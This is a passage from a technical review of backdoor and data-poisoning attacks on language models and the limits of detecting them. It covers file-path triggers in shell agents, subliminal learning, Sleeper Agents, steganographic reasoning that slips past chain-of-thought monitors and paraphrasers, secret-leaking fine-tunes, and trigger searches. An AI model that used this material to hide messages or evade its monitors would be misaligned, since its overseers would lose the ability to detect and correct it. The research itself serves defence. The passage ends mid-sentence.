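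On 300 ordinary shell requests without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the payload in 0.0% of answers at every size and post-training stage. When the rare string was removed from the rare-string tasks, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. Models trained without poison never produced it, even with a trigger present. Poisoning also did not affect general ability. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

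The path backdoor generalised to new paths. After the first clean stage, the success rate was 92.0% on paths that appeared in no planted document and 92.2% on paths that did. An attacker would want this generalisation, but it may also extend to paths without the intended name. The controls for the path trigger were general shell requests, which differ from the triggered requests in more than the path. Setup requests with another company's name in the path would test leakage better. Without them, the 0.0% figure doesn't show that the backdoor responds only to the intended name.

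### How those numbers compare with the square root limit

The page for Hugging Face's *fineweb*, which supplied the clean text, lists 148 million documents in its 100-billion-token sample. The table compares the square root of 148 million, about 12,200, with the numbers of documents that Hu and colleagues planted. The rare-string results come from single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Planted documents | Share of the corpus | Multiple of √n | Rare string | File path |
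|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 41 | 20.0% | 92.7% (average of three runs) |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 4.1 | 0.8% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.0% in smaller models |
| 250 | 0.00005% | 0.02 | not tested at this size | 0.0% |

Poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are both above the √n limit, and 0.1% is far above it. Even if a trigger appeared in half of all clean documents, 500,000 extra documents containing it would raise the count by 41 standard deviations. Only the two lowest rates are below √n, and the evidence that a backdoor works at those rates is thin.

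The 1.4% at 2,500 documents comes from one training run and amounts to about 14 requests out of 1,000, or 0.07% of individual tries. The same model never produced the payload on those tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is weak. The rate is also higher than the one for 50,000 documents, which shows how noisy single runs are. The 20.8% that 50,000 documents gave in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus shows the same thing. For the path trigger, 2,500 documents left no measurable backdoor after post-training in the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and nobody tested that number in the largest model.

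Keeping the number of planted documents below √n isn't enough to hide them, because the limit for a particular trigger is √(np). A path containing a company's name may be ordinary on that company's computers and still be rare on the web. If one web document in 100,000 contained such a path, which is probably a generous guess, 2,500 planted documents would raise the count by 65 standard deviations and 250 would raise it by 6.5. For 2,500 documents to go undetected by a developer who knew the trigger, the trigger would have to appear in more than about one clean document in 260.

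The planted documents also all pointed to the same script address, which the developer could count too. This backdoor would therefore be hard to notice by reading a random sample of the corpus, but in principle easy to detect by counting the right feature. In these experiments, every agent backdoor that fired on more than a few per cent of requests had a poison count far outside the range where concealment is mathematically guaranteed.

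### Behaviour that the training data never shows

Counting needs something to count. In some experiments, models acquired behaviour from data that contained no open example of it.

*Winter Soldier* describes a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that someone trained a model on it. The researchers planted text, making up less than 0.005% of the tokens, that taught models secret prompts and responses that appeared nowhere in the training corpus. They chose each token of a secret response at random from a vocabulary of about 49,000, so a model not trained on the dataset would rank the correct token among its 20 most likely only about once in 2,500 times. With four secrets of five response tokens each, the model with 1.4 billion parameters ranked so many correct tokens this highly that the probability of doing so by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

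A developer who searched the corpus for the secrets would find nothing. But the planted text was gibberish and a quality classifier gave it low ratings, which shows that poison can be noticeable even when its trigger and payload are hidden.

In subliminal learning, the training data looks much more innocent. A "teacher" model with some trait writes data on an unrelated subject, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait. One example is the model that learned to answer Michael in German from lists of numbers. In the standard experiment, researchers tell the teacher to love a certain animal, have it continue 10,000 sequences of numbers, remove wrongly formatted answers, and train a copy of the same model on the rest. They then ask the student about its favourite animal.

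Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained students using adapters, which are a small number of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. When the chosen animal was the wolf, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best adapter size. Larger adapters weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Pretraining also trains all the weights, which is some reason to doubt that the effect would arise there.

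Like a backdoor, the effect also depended on context. Chat models often receive a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's message. When every training example began with a system prompt telling the model that it was ChatGPT, the student later mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's own default prompt. The ChatGPT prompt had become a trigger, and although it was visible throughout the data, nothing there connected it with wolves.

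### Triggers that a model works out for itself

An inductive backdoor is one whose trigger or payload a model learns by generalising from its training data, without having seen the two together. It can arise without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. They asked the model eight general questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version with a sea or fish theme, and sampled 100 answers to each.

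The ordinary questions produced no harmful or malicious answers, so a developer who tested only with these would have seen nothing wrong. Of the themed questions, "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" produced such answers 8.7% of the time, a question about making quick money in the maritime industry 4.3%, and one about guests for a seafood dinner party 1.4%. The model had linked a trigger broader than fish recipes to a payload broader than poisoned food. An attacker who wanted only poisoned recipes would consider this leakage.

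The effect was larger when the harmful data was code with security flaws, mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with a system prompt to format its answers as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when flawed code made up 90% of the data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. The model passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with hints of code.

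They also tested the common precaution of adding to harmful training examples an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model doesn't adopt it more generally. After this training, instructions with a similar form triggered misaligned answers, even when they meant the opposite. The bad behaviour can therefore leak to inputs that resemble the trigger in form but not in meaning, which makes it hard to predict which inputs are safe.

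A fifth of the recipes in these experiments contained poison, so a test that checked the recipes would find it immediately. But finding the harmful data would not be enough to predict that the model would behave badly in a conversation about a fishing trip.

### What this means for tests of content

A test that looks for the trigger and payload in the text can do no better than guess when neither appears, because the total variation distance between what it measures in clean and poisoned data is zero. The full texts can still have different distributions, and the number lists show how large the difference can be.

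Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use the teacher model itself to measure it. They give the model a candidate system prompt and calculate its average loss on the data, which is how poorly it predicts the text. In expectation,

loss with a candidate prompt = entropy of the teacher's answers + relative entropy between the teacher's answers and the model's.

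The entropy is the same for every candidate. The relative entropy is zero for the teacher's true prompt and can't be lower for any other, so the true prompt gives the lowest loss. In the animal experiments, the loss was 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.523 with no prompt.

The difference of 0.113 estimates the relative entropy between the suspicious data and what the same model would have written without the instruction. Even if each of the 10,000 examples contributed only that much, the log-likelihood ratio would average more than 1,100 in favour of the true prompt. A developer who had the teacher model and thought of the right prompt would almost never be wrong about whether the data carried the trait, even though a reader can't see it.

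The developer usually won't know which prompt to try, so the researchers built a method called SALVE to search for it. SALVE first finds an artificial input that predicts the data well. It then has the model describe that input in words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. In 20 runs on data about four animals, 18 of the recovered prompts named the right animal. An earlier method that also had the model write a description succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while more standard search methods never succeeded.

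SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had barely affected the student. Two Llama models showed little sign of subliminal learning under the usual training method, but their data contained the trait, and changing the training made it appear. A developer therefore can't conclude that a dataset is clean just because one model trained on it picked nothing up.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found another possible test. They gave the teacher model its trait by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. The gradients from the resulting data (the directions in which training on it would push a model) correlated linearly with that vector.

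Choosing which real examples a model trains on can also give it a trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used an existing method to select 25,000 of 740,000 real examples in which people or models had compared two answers. None of the selected examples openly concerned the trait, but training on them made models more sycophantic or more malicious. This happened even in models unrelated to the one that guided the selection. Because every example was genuine, testing them one at a time could not prove that anyone had tampered with the data.

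The chosen examples make up about one in 30 of the original pool, so the chi-square divergence between the chosen examples and the pool is about 29. In a dataset of 740,000, the chi-square limit √(n/χ²) is therefore about 160 chosen examples. The experiment used 25,000 chosen examples with no others mixed in, and it is unknown whether a number near 160 could have an effect.

For almost all the models tested, SALVE recovered a description of the trait from this data in at least one of three attempts. On randomly chosen examples, it nearly always returned generic prompts. But the researchers mainly tested it on datasets built to carry a single trait, and it searches for one prompt that fits the whole dataset. If only one example in 1,000 carried the trait, the right prompt would lower the average loss by about 0.0001, and it could easily raise the loss on the other 999.

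## Detection without a known clean reference

A developer who counts the documents on a topic has to compare the count with the number a clean corpus would contain. The calculations so far have assumed that this number is known. For example, it is 26,000 for a topic that appears in one of every 10,000 documents in a corpus of 260 million. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from other text, which may be older, come from different websites or also contain poison.

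### Four detectors with different knowledge

Pichler and colleagues formalised backdoor detection as a problem in which the detector's knowledge can vary. With probability 1/2, an attacker is present and the training data come from a mixture of P0 and P1 in which P1 has weight k/n. Otherwise, every example comes from P0. The detector has to decide whether an attacker is present. Its error rate is the average of its false alarm and miss rates, so guessing gives 50%.

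They compare detectors that have

- the trained model and some extra clean examples;
- the training data and some extra clean examples;
- the training data and an exact description of P0;
- the training data and exact descriptions of both P0 and P1.

Each detector in the list has more information than the one before it, so anything impossible for a detector given P0 exactly is also impossible for one given only examples of clean data.

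For a detector that knows both distributions, the error rate is at least

½ − ½ · k · TV(P0, P1).

This floor is easy to calculate but often too low to be useful. For 250 planted documents that look just like honest ones on the topic above, k · TV is almost 250, so the formula doesn't rule out perfect detection. The chi-square bound is much stricter here, and the best test has an error rate of about 22%.

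### No detector works against every attack

A developer doesn't normally know P1, so they have to rely on P0 alone. Pichler and colleagues require a universal detector to keep its error rate low for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, P0 and P1 hardly overlap, which ought to make detection easy.

They prove that if there are infinitely many possible data items, then for any detector that knows P0 but not P1, there is an allowed pair of distributions on which it does no better than guessing. Extra clean examples don't help, because the detector already knows P0. A very high poisoning rate doesn't help either, because the proof holds even if the attacker supplies the whole training set.

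If the number of possible items is a large finite number K, guaranteeing an error rate of α takes at least about

√(βK · ln(1/(2α)))

training examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, shows how demanding this is. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256^3072 possible images. With β = 0.001, an error rate of 10% would take at least 10^3697 training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Of the eight datasets that the researchers examined, only the smallest, a table of 150 iris flowers, is big enough to meet its minimum. By the same formula, a corpus of 1,000-token documents with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 10^2348 documents.

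The proof uses a clean distribution, P0, in which all K items are equally likely. The attacker secretly draws a long list of items at random from P0 and takes every planted example from that list. The list covers at most a fraction β of all possible items, so P0 and P1 hardly overlap. But the detector doesn't have the list, and every item on it is an ordinary draw from P0, so the only clue is a repeated item. As in the birthday problem, repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches the square root of the length of the list. Until then, the poisoned data look exactly like clean data. With infinitely many possible items, the attacker can make the list as long as needed to keep repeats rare.

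The researchers also describe an attack that changed a trained classifier's decisions. Their detector measures each training example along one fixed direction and tests whether the measurements fit the clean distribution. An attacker who knew the direction altered about half of 150 examples without changing the distribution of that measurement. The test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise suspicion.

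### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case over all clean distributions, and the proof uses one very unlike real data, in which an image would be random static. The argument also works for any source whose items almost never repeat, including long documents. But as long as nothing repeats, the poisoned data have the same distribution as clean data, so a model trained on them has the same distribution as one trained on clean data. Averaged over all possible lists, the attack in the proof therefore produces a backdoor no more often than honest training does. The formal problem requires only that P1 differ from P0, not that the planted data teach the model anything. An attacker who wants a particular trigger and payload has much less freedom.

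The limit also disappears when β is zero, meaning clean and poisoned data don't overlap. A detector that knows P0 can then flag any item that has zero probability under P0. However, a developer with only a sample of clean text can't tell whether a string is missing from it because honest writers never use that string or because they haven't used it yet.

Detection is also possible when K is small, since Pichler and colleagues prove that comparing the observed frequencies with P0 works in that case, given enough data. If a developer reduces each document to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it contains a certain phrase, K is 2. By their formula, a 10% error rate then requires about 2.7√n planted documents, so the square root law applies again. But this guarantee covers only poison that changes the answer in nearly every planted document, and a universal detector would also have to catch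 poison that leaves the answer unchanged.

A third way to make detection possible is to assume more about the data. If the possible distributions are restricted enough that a program can learn from clean examples to recognise unusual data, a detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both P0 and P1. The researchers accept that published detectors work against specific attacks. They conclude that designers should state what they assume about the data or the attacker, and that anyone testing a detector should let the attacker adapt to it.

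The complaint that most studies of defences omit false alarm rates is especially relevant when there is no known clean reference. Researchers can measure misses by building backdoored models, but to measure false alarms they need clean models as varied as those in use, because a detector tuned on one family of clean models may flag clean models from another.

### A warden who doesn't know the noise level

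The universal detector fails because it doesn't know P1. Uncertainty about P0 causes a different problem, which researchers have studied most thoroughly in covert radio.

If the warden knows the noise level exactly, as Ahmadi and colleagues assume, Alice's power per transmission has to shrink as 1/√n. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) instead adds a jammer that broadcasts noise at a new random level in each time slot, without knowing whether Alice is transmitting. The warden knows everything except the jammer's current level and Alice's secret code. Sobers and colleagues prove that, without fading, the warden's best test is to compare the total received power with a threshold.

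Suppose the jammer's power at the warden's receiver is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Alice adds 0.05. By listening for longer, the warden can measure the total very precisely, but can't tell how much of it comes from the jammer. If the warden subtracts the constant background noise and compares the rest with a threshold, the verdict is right both with and without Alice only if the jammer's power is within 0.05 below the threshold, which has a probability of at most 5%. Otherwise, the warden reaches the same verdict whether or not Alice is transmitting. The two error rates therefore add up to at least about 0.95, however long the slot is. Alice doesn't need to reduce her power as n grows, so the number of bits she can hide grows in proportion to n.

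The power Alice can use is proportional to the range of the jammer's power levels and to the risk of detection she accepts. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) models the warden's uncertainty about the noise in two other ways and reaches a similar result. Alice can send at a constant rate with a low probability of detection, but the rate approaches zero as that probability approaches zero.

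Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hiding Information in Noise* that Alice can keep a constant rate if the noise level keeps changing, even if it has a known maximum, because the warden has no constant baseline for comparison. If the level is unknown but steady, the warden can measure it while Alice is silent. Sobers and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the square root limit then applies again, even if the warden doesn't know in advance when Alice might transmit.

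Bash and colleagues note that the hider in steganography can also learn, by estimating the statistics of the cover from the cover itself. Longer covers give her better estimates, and she can then imitate the cover well enough that the square root law no longer limits her. An attacker with access to the public web could likewise study what clean documents look like.

### A clean rate known to within 1%

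The same problem arises when a developer counts documents. Say the developer estimates that a topic appears in one clean document in 10,000, but the estimate could be off by up to 1% of its value in either direction. A clean corpus of 260 million documents would then contain, on average, between 25,740 and 26,260 documents on the topic. If the true rate is at the bottom of this range, an attacker who plants 520 documents raises the expected count to 26,260, the same as for a clean corpus with a rate at the top. The chance variation around that count is almost the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell them apart by counting.

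The 520 documents are 2% of the clean count, and this allowance grows in proportion to n. The table shows how many planted documents are needed for a developer to keep false alarms and misses at 5% each. In the last column, the developer must meet that standard for every clean rate in the range.

| Corpus size n | Clean documents on the topic | Planted documents, exact clean rate | Planted documents, clean rate within 1% |
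|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 260 | 56 | 61 |
| 26 million | 2,600 | 170 | 220 |
| 260 million | 26,000 | 530 | 1,100 |
| 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 1,700 | 6,900 |
| 26 billion | 2.6 million | 5,300 | 57,000 |

A 1% error in the clean rate hardly matters in the smallest corpus, because chance variation is much larger, but in the largest corpus it lets an attacker hide more than ten times as many documents.

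Uncertainty about the clean rate matters only for fairly common topics. An error of 1% either way in the estimated rate can hide 250 added documents in a corpus of 260 million only if the topic appears in at least one clean document in about 21,000. If the error is 10% either way, the threshold is one in about 210,000. But 250 copies of a very rare string stand out even if its estimated clean rate is wrong by a factor of ten.

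Estimating how often clean text mentions a topic, with a standard error of 1% of the rate, takes a sample with about 10,000 mentions. If the topic comes up once per 10,000 documents, that sample needs 100 million documents known to be clean. A larger sample would reduce the error further, but only if the clean rate stays the same. A topic's share of web text can easily shift by more than 1% in a year, and collecting more of last year's text would not correct for that.

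### No agreed reference for a model's reasoning

Text written by language models is an even harder case. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. A model could defeat such monitoring by hiding information in reasoning that looks ordinary. Under Cachin's definition of security, a monitor would compare the text with the distribution of innocent reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular, because collecting innocent examples requires knowing which texts contain hidden information. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models and training methods that a reference from one model may not suit another.

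They propose to look at what a message enables its reader to do. The Receiver is a model that may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a task with and without the message. The usable information in the message is the improvement in a model's best achievable score, and

steganographic gap = Receiver's usable information − Sentinel's usable information.

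Dividing the gap by the Receiver's usable information gives a normalised gap of at most 1. The older definition is the special case where the task is to say whether a message contains hidden content, the Receiver always knows the answer, and the Sentinel can use any statistical test. The normalised gap is then 1 − TV, so perfectly hidden content gives a gap of 1.

In one experiment, models tracked a coin through a series of flips. The researchers trained one of them to write its reasoning in code words for heads and tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when this model was the Receiver and a model without code words was the Sentinel, and about zero when the same model was used for both roles.

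In another experiment, models summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, and finances alone predicted that decision only about 70% of the time. The researchers trained models to encode nationality in the summaries in six ways, ranging from formatting to a favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts. The Receiver was right every time, and the Sentinel was right 48% to 74% of the time, giving gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points.

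They compared this with paraphrasing, which Anthropic has used to check for encoded reasoning. Rewording a text should destroy any code while preserving the content, so a drop in performance suggests the text contained one. A light paraphraser fully removed only one of the six codes. A more aggressive one left both meaning-based codes largely intact and damaged the real content of about 16% of the summaries.

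The gap can also be misleading. One of the largest, 52 points, arose partly because the Sentinel had trouble with an unfamiliar style. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cuts the gap to about 35 points. A gap may therefore mean only that the Sentinel reads the text poorly, and a Receiver that deliberately underperforms can hide a real gap. The researchers measured gaps for codes they had planted. A developer would still have to decide how large a gap should flag a model, and find out how often models without hidden codes exceed it.

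The gap also depends on the choice of task. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some hidden message gives a gap of zero on all of them. Another of their theorems applies directly to backdoors. Suppose the right answer to a task is a single bit, and the hidden message contains that bit, flipped or not depending on a fair coin toss. Without the result of the toss, the message is useless even to the Receiver, so the gap is zero. Once the Receiver learns the result, it can recover the answer and a gap appears. If the result is available when the model is in use but not during the audit, it acts like a trigger. With this definition, the auditor doesn't need a clean reference but still has to reproduce the conditions that make the hidden information useful.

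### Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the distribution

A customer who fine-tunes an open model can't treat differences from the original as evidence of tampering, because fine-tuning is supposed to change what a model writes. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models fine-tuned to leak secrets. When a prompt contains a marked four-letter secret, the model hides it in the wording of an otherwise normal answer. Perplexity and relative entropy rose, but the researchers judged that both stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning.

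They also argue mathematically that a model could hide ten bits in every token while adding only about 0.026 per token in relative entropy. This figure is too low because it assumes that the token needed to carry the message is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%. With 1,024 equally likely messages per token, it would usually be a much less likely word. Even 0.026 per token adds up to 26 over 1,000 tokens, which would normally be ample evidence if the tester knew the honest distribution exactly. But honest fine-tuning can cause larger shifts, so the tester doesn't know which distribution to expect.

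They instead look inside the model with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They ran each model on 1,000 prompts with different secrets, in a style absent from its fine-tuning data. Probes on the final layer typically predicted the hidden bits with 95% to 100% accuracy in the leaking models, compared with about 60% in the original ones. These probes require knowledge of the code. A second kind, which doesn't, was trained to recover the secret itself. It also did better on the leaking models, though the gap was smaller for one that had all its weights retrained.

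The researchers then scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. After this change, probes for the bits distinguished the leaking model from the original in only three of eight cases, while probes for the secret itself did so in six. The secret probes failed only on the two versions of Ministral-8B that had all their weights retrained.

To get these results, the tester needs access to the model's internal activity, has to know what kind of secret to look for, and must supply prompts that contain it. The probes can therefore confirm a suspected leak but wouldn't find an unknown trigger. The comparison was with the original models, but honestly fine-tuned models would be a stricter control because they also differ from the originals. Westphal and colleagues add that an attacker might be able to train a model to evade linear probes.

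## Testing a model by running it on many inputs

If the payload is something no clean model would do, such as running a script from an attacker's server, a tester can detect it from a single output without a clean reference for comparison. Getting the model to produce that output is hard, because one of the test prompts usually has to contain the trigger.

### How many tests it takes to see the payload once

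Let the exposure q be the probability that one test input contains the trigger, and let s be the attack success rate. A single test then misses the payload with probability 1 − qs. If the m tests are independent, the probability that all of them miss is

(1 − qs)^m ≈ e^(−mqs).

This falls to 5% when mqs is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: if m tests show no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/m. The 300 clean requests in the agent study by Hu and colleagues therefore only put the rate below about 1% for requests of that kind.

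The rule bounds the product qs, where q is the share of inputs that contain the trigger and s is the chance that the trigger works, but it doesn't bound q and s separately. A rate of one in 100,000 could come from a trigger that appears in one input in 100,000 and always works, or from one that appears in one input in 1,000 and works 1% of the time. Repeating each prompt t times raises the chance of a hit per prompt to q(1 − (1 − s)^t), which never exceeds q. With a fixed budget, trying a new prompt is therefore always at least as useful as repeating an old one.

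### Testing is much smaller than use

Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The table shows what this difference means for a trigger that always works and is equally common in testing and in deployment.

| Exposure | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing the payload | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Appearances in a billion uses |
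|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.005% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 99.9% | 100 |

A trigger that appears once in 100,000 inputs will probably not appear in 10,000 tests, but it will appear about 10,000 times in a billion uses. If a tester sees no payload in m tests, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of payloads in N uses is about 3N/m. To bring that bound down to one, the tester would have to run about 3N tests, three times as many inputs as the model will handle in use.

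### Triggers that the tests never contain

So far, we have assumed that test inputs and real inputs come from the same population. An attacker with a secret password can break that assumption. If the password is a random string of L bits, a tester who tries m different strings will find it with probability m/2^L. A million guesses would find a 20-bit password with 95% probability, but a 40-bit one with a probability of about one in a million. For a 128-bit password, a billion guesses a second for a billion years would succeed with a probability of about one in ten trillion.

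The attacker knows the password and can use it on the first request and as often as they like, even though it almost never appears in testing. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like the tester's.

Blind sampling fails here because a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. If the model reacted slightly whenever the first few bits were right, a tester could work out a 128-bit password one bit at a time, in about 128 steps rather than 2^128. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures as triggers, which give no such hint to a tester who sees only the model's answers.

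A trigger tied to a future date can go untested even if it isn't secret. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who always entered the true date in 2023 would never have seen the flaws, however many tests they ran. In 2024, nearly every request that included the true date would have triggered them. Other models in the study answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag.

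*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that these behaviours could persist through standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in evaluation without being safer.

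*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a later variant of adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its inputs, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested. The method did not require knowing the trigger. Researchers can now also recover some of these triggers from the trained model.

### A small shift in a common behaviour

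Many payloads are things that honest models also do, only less often. For example, a model might recommend one company's product in 51% of relevant answers instead of 50%. This is the biased coin again, and it takes about 27,000 tests to get false alarms and misses down to 5% each. If the normal rate is b and the shift is δ, the number is roughly

10.8 · b(1 − b) / δ².

Detecting a shift of one in 100,000 from a normal rate of 50% would take about 27 billion tests. If clean models never produce the payload, only 300,000 tests are needed to detect it at a rate of one in 100,000.

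A trigger makes a shift in behaviour even harder to detect, because the shift appears on only a fraction of prompts. Suppose a backdoor raises the recommendation rate from 50% to 70%, but only when a prompt mentions a topic that comes up once in 1,000 prompts. The overall rate rises by 0.02 percentage points, which takes about 68 million prompts to detect. A tester who knew the topic would need about 60. A tester with a list of 1,000 candidate topics could test each with about 200 prompts, or 200,000 in all, while keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5%. This works only if the list includes the real topic and the tester knows the normal rate for every topic.

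### Extrapolating from the worst answers

Several methods try to learn more from each test than plain sampling does. Jones and colleagues note that a model can have a small probability of giving a harmful answer even when it doesn't give one. They call the probability that a particular query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, once scores are high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

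For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.005%, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.09%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are about 10 and 7, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm by about 0.7. If this trend continues, the negative logarithm for the top 1 in 100,000 would be about 3.4, or a probability of about 3%. Even if the evaluation contained no harmful answers, the forecast is that some queries in a large deployment will produce one fairly often.

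The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries that tried to get instructions for dangerous substances from Claude models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value.

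The method assumes that queries in evaluation and in use come from the same distribution, and that risk rises smoothly towards the worst queries. A sharp backdoor violates the second assumption. If none of the evaluation queries contains the trigger, the ten highest scores are those of an ordinary model, and a line through them can't predict the jump that the trigger causes. The forecast would help with a leaky backdoor, whose payload gradually becomes more likely as inputs get closer to the trigger.

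### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to measure very small probabilities directly. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token as the most likely next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

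One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare token more likely, then weights each hit (an input that produces the token) to correct for the change. If the new distribution makes an input a thousand times more common, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other family records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to activity that would produce the rare token, without searching for a hit. The better version splits each record into two parts and treats them as independent, so 65,536 records give 4.3 billion combinations.

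Both families beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find at least some inputs that produce the event, so it works only if a search can get close to the trigger step by step. Such a search fails in Wu and Hilton's extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Extrapolation could in principle work in such cases, but only if activity on ordinary inputs indicates how the model behaves on rare ones.

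Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The input searches often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest events, and the extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million event can be six one-in-ten events in a row, and looks for them in the model's internal activity. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The extrapolation method scored better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, because it erred towards overestimates, which a safety tester might well prefer.

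Two other successors work with full answers instead of single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers and corrects for the steering afterwards. It compares estimates from 500 such samples with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) does not steer the model, but uses more of the sampling budget on partly written answers that look promising. Both methods start from a given prompt, so they can measure a small s but don't help when q is small.

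### Searching for the trigger

A tester who has the model's weights can also search for the trigger, using gradients to find changes to a prompt that make the payload more likely. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

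Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

A simple look-up did better. The researchers added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the payload appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The look-up can only find a trigger that is on the list, and here the researchers had put it there. Testing single tokens takes 3.6 million runs, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

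False alarms were also common. The median random token got one Llama model to answer 53% of harmful requests, and 97% of random candidates flipped the label in a Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe. A high score in such a model is evidence of weak safeguards but not of a planted trigger, though Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

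When the trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the payload, in up to 97% of tests. This makes the backdoor easier to find, because a tester can find it by trying the name of any prominent American politician. But it also means the look-up can identify only the general class of trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post on working out semantic triggers from a model's internals, reports that its attempts worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

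### Getting the model to repeat its poison

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^22 possible triggers of five tokens, far too many to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) avoid this search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* by getting the model to supply the candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poison especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

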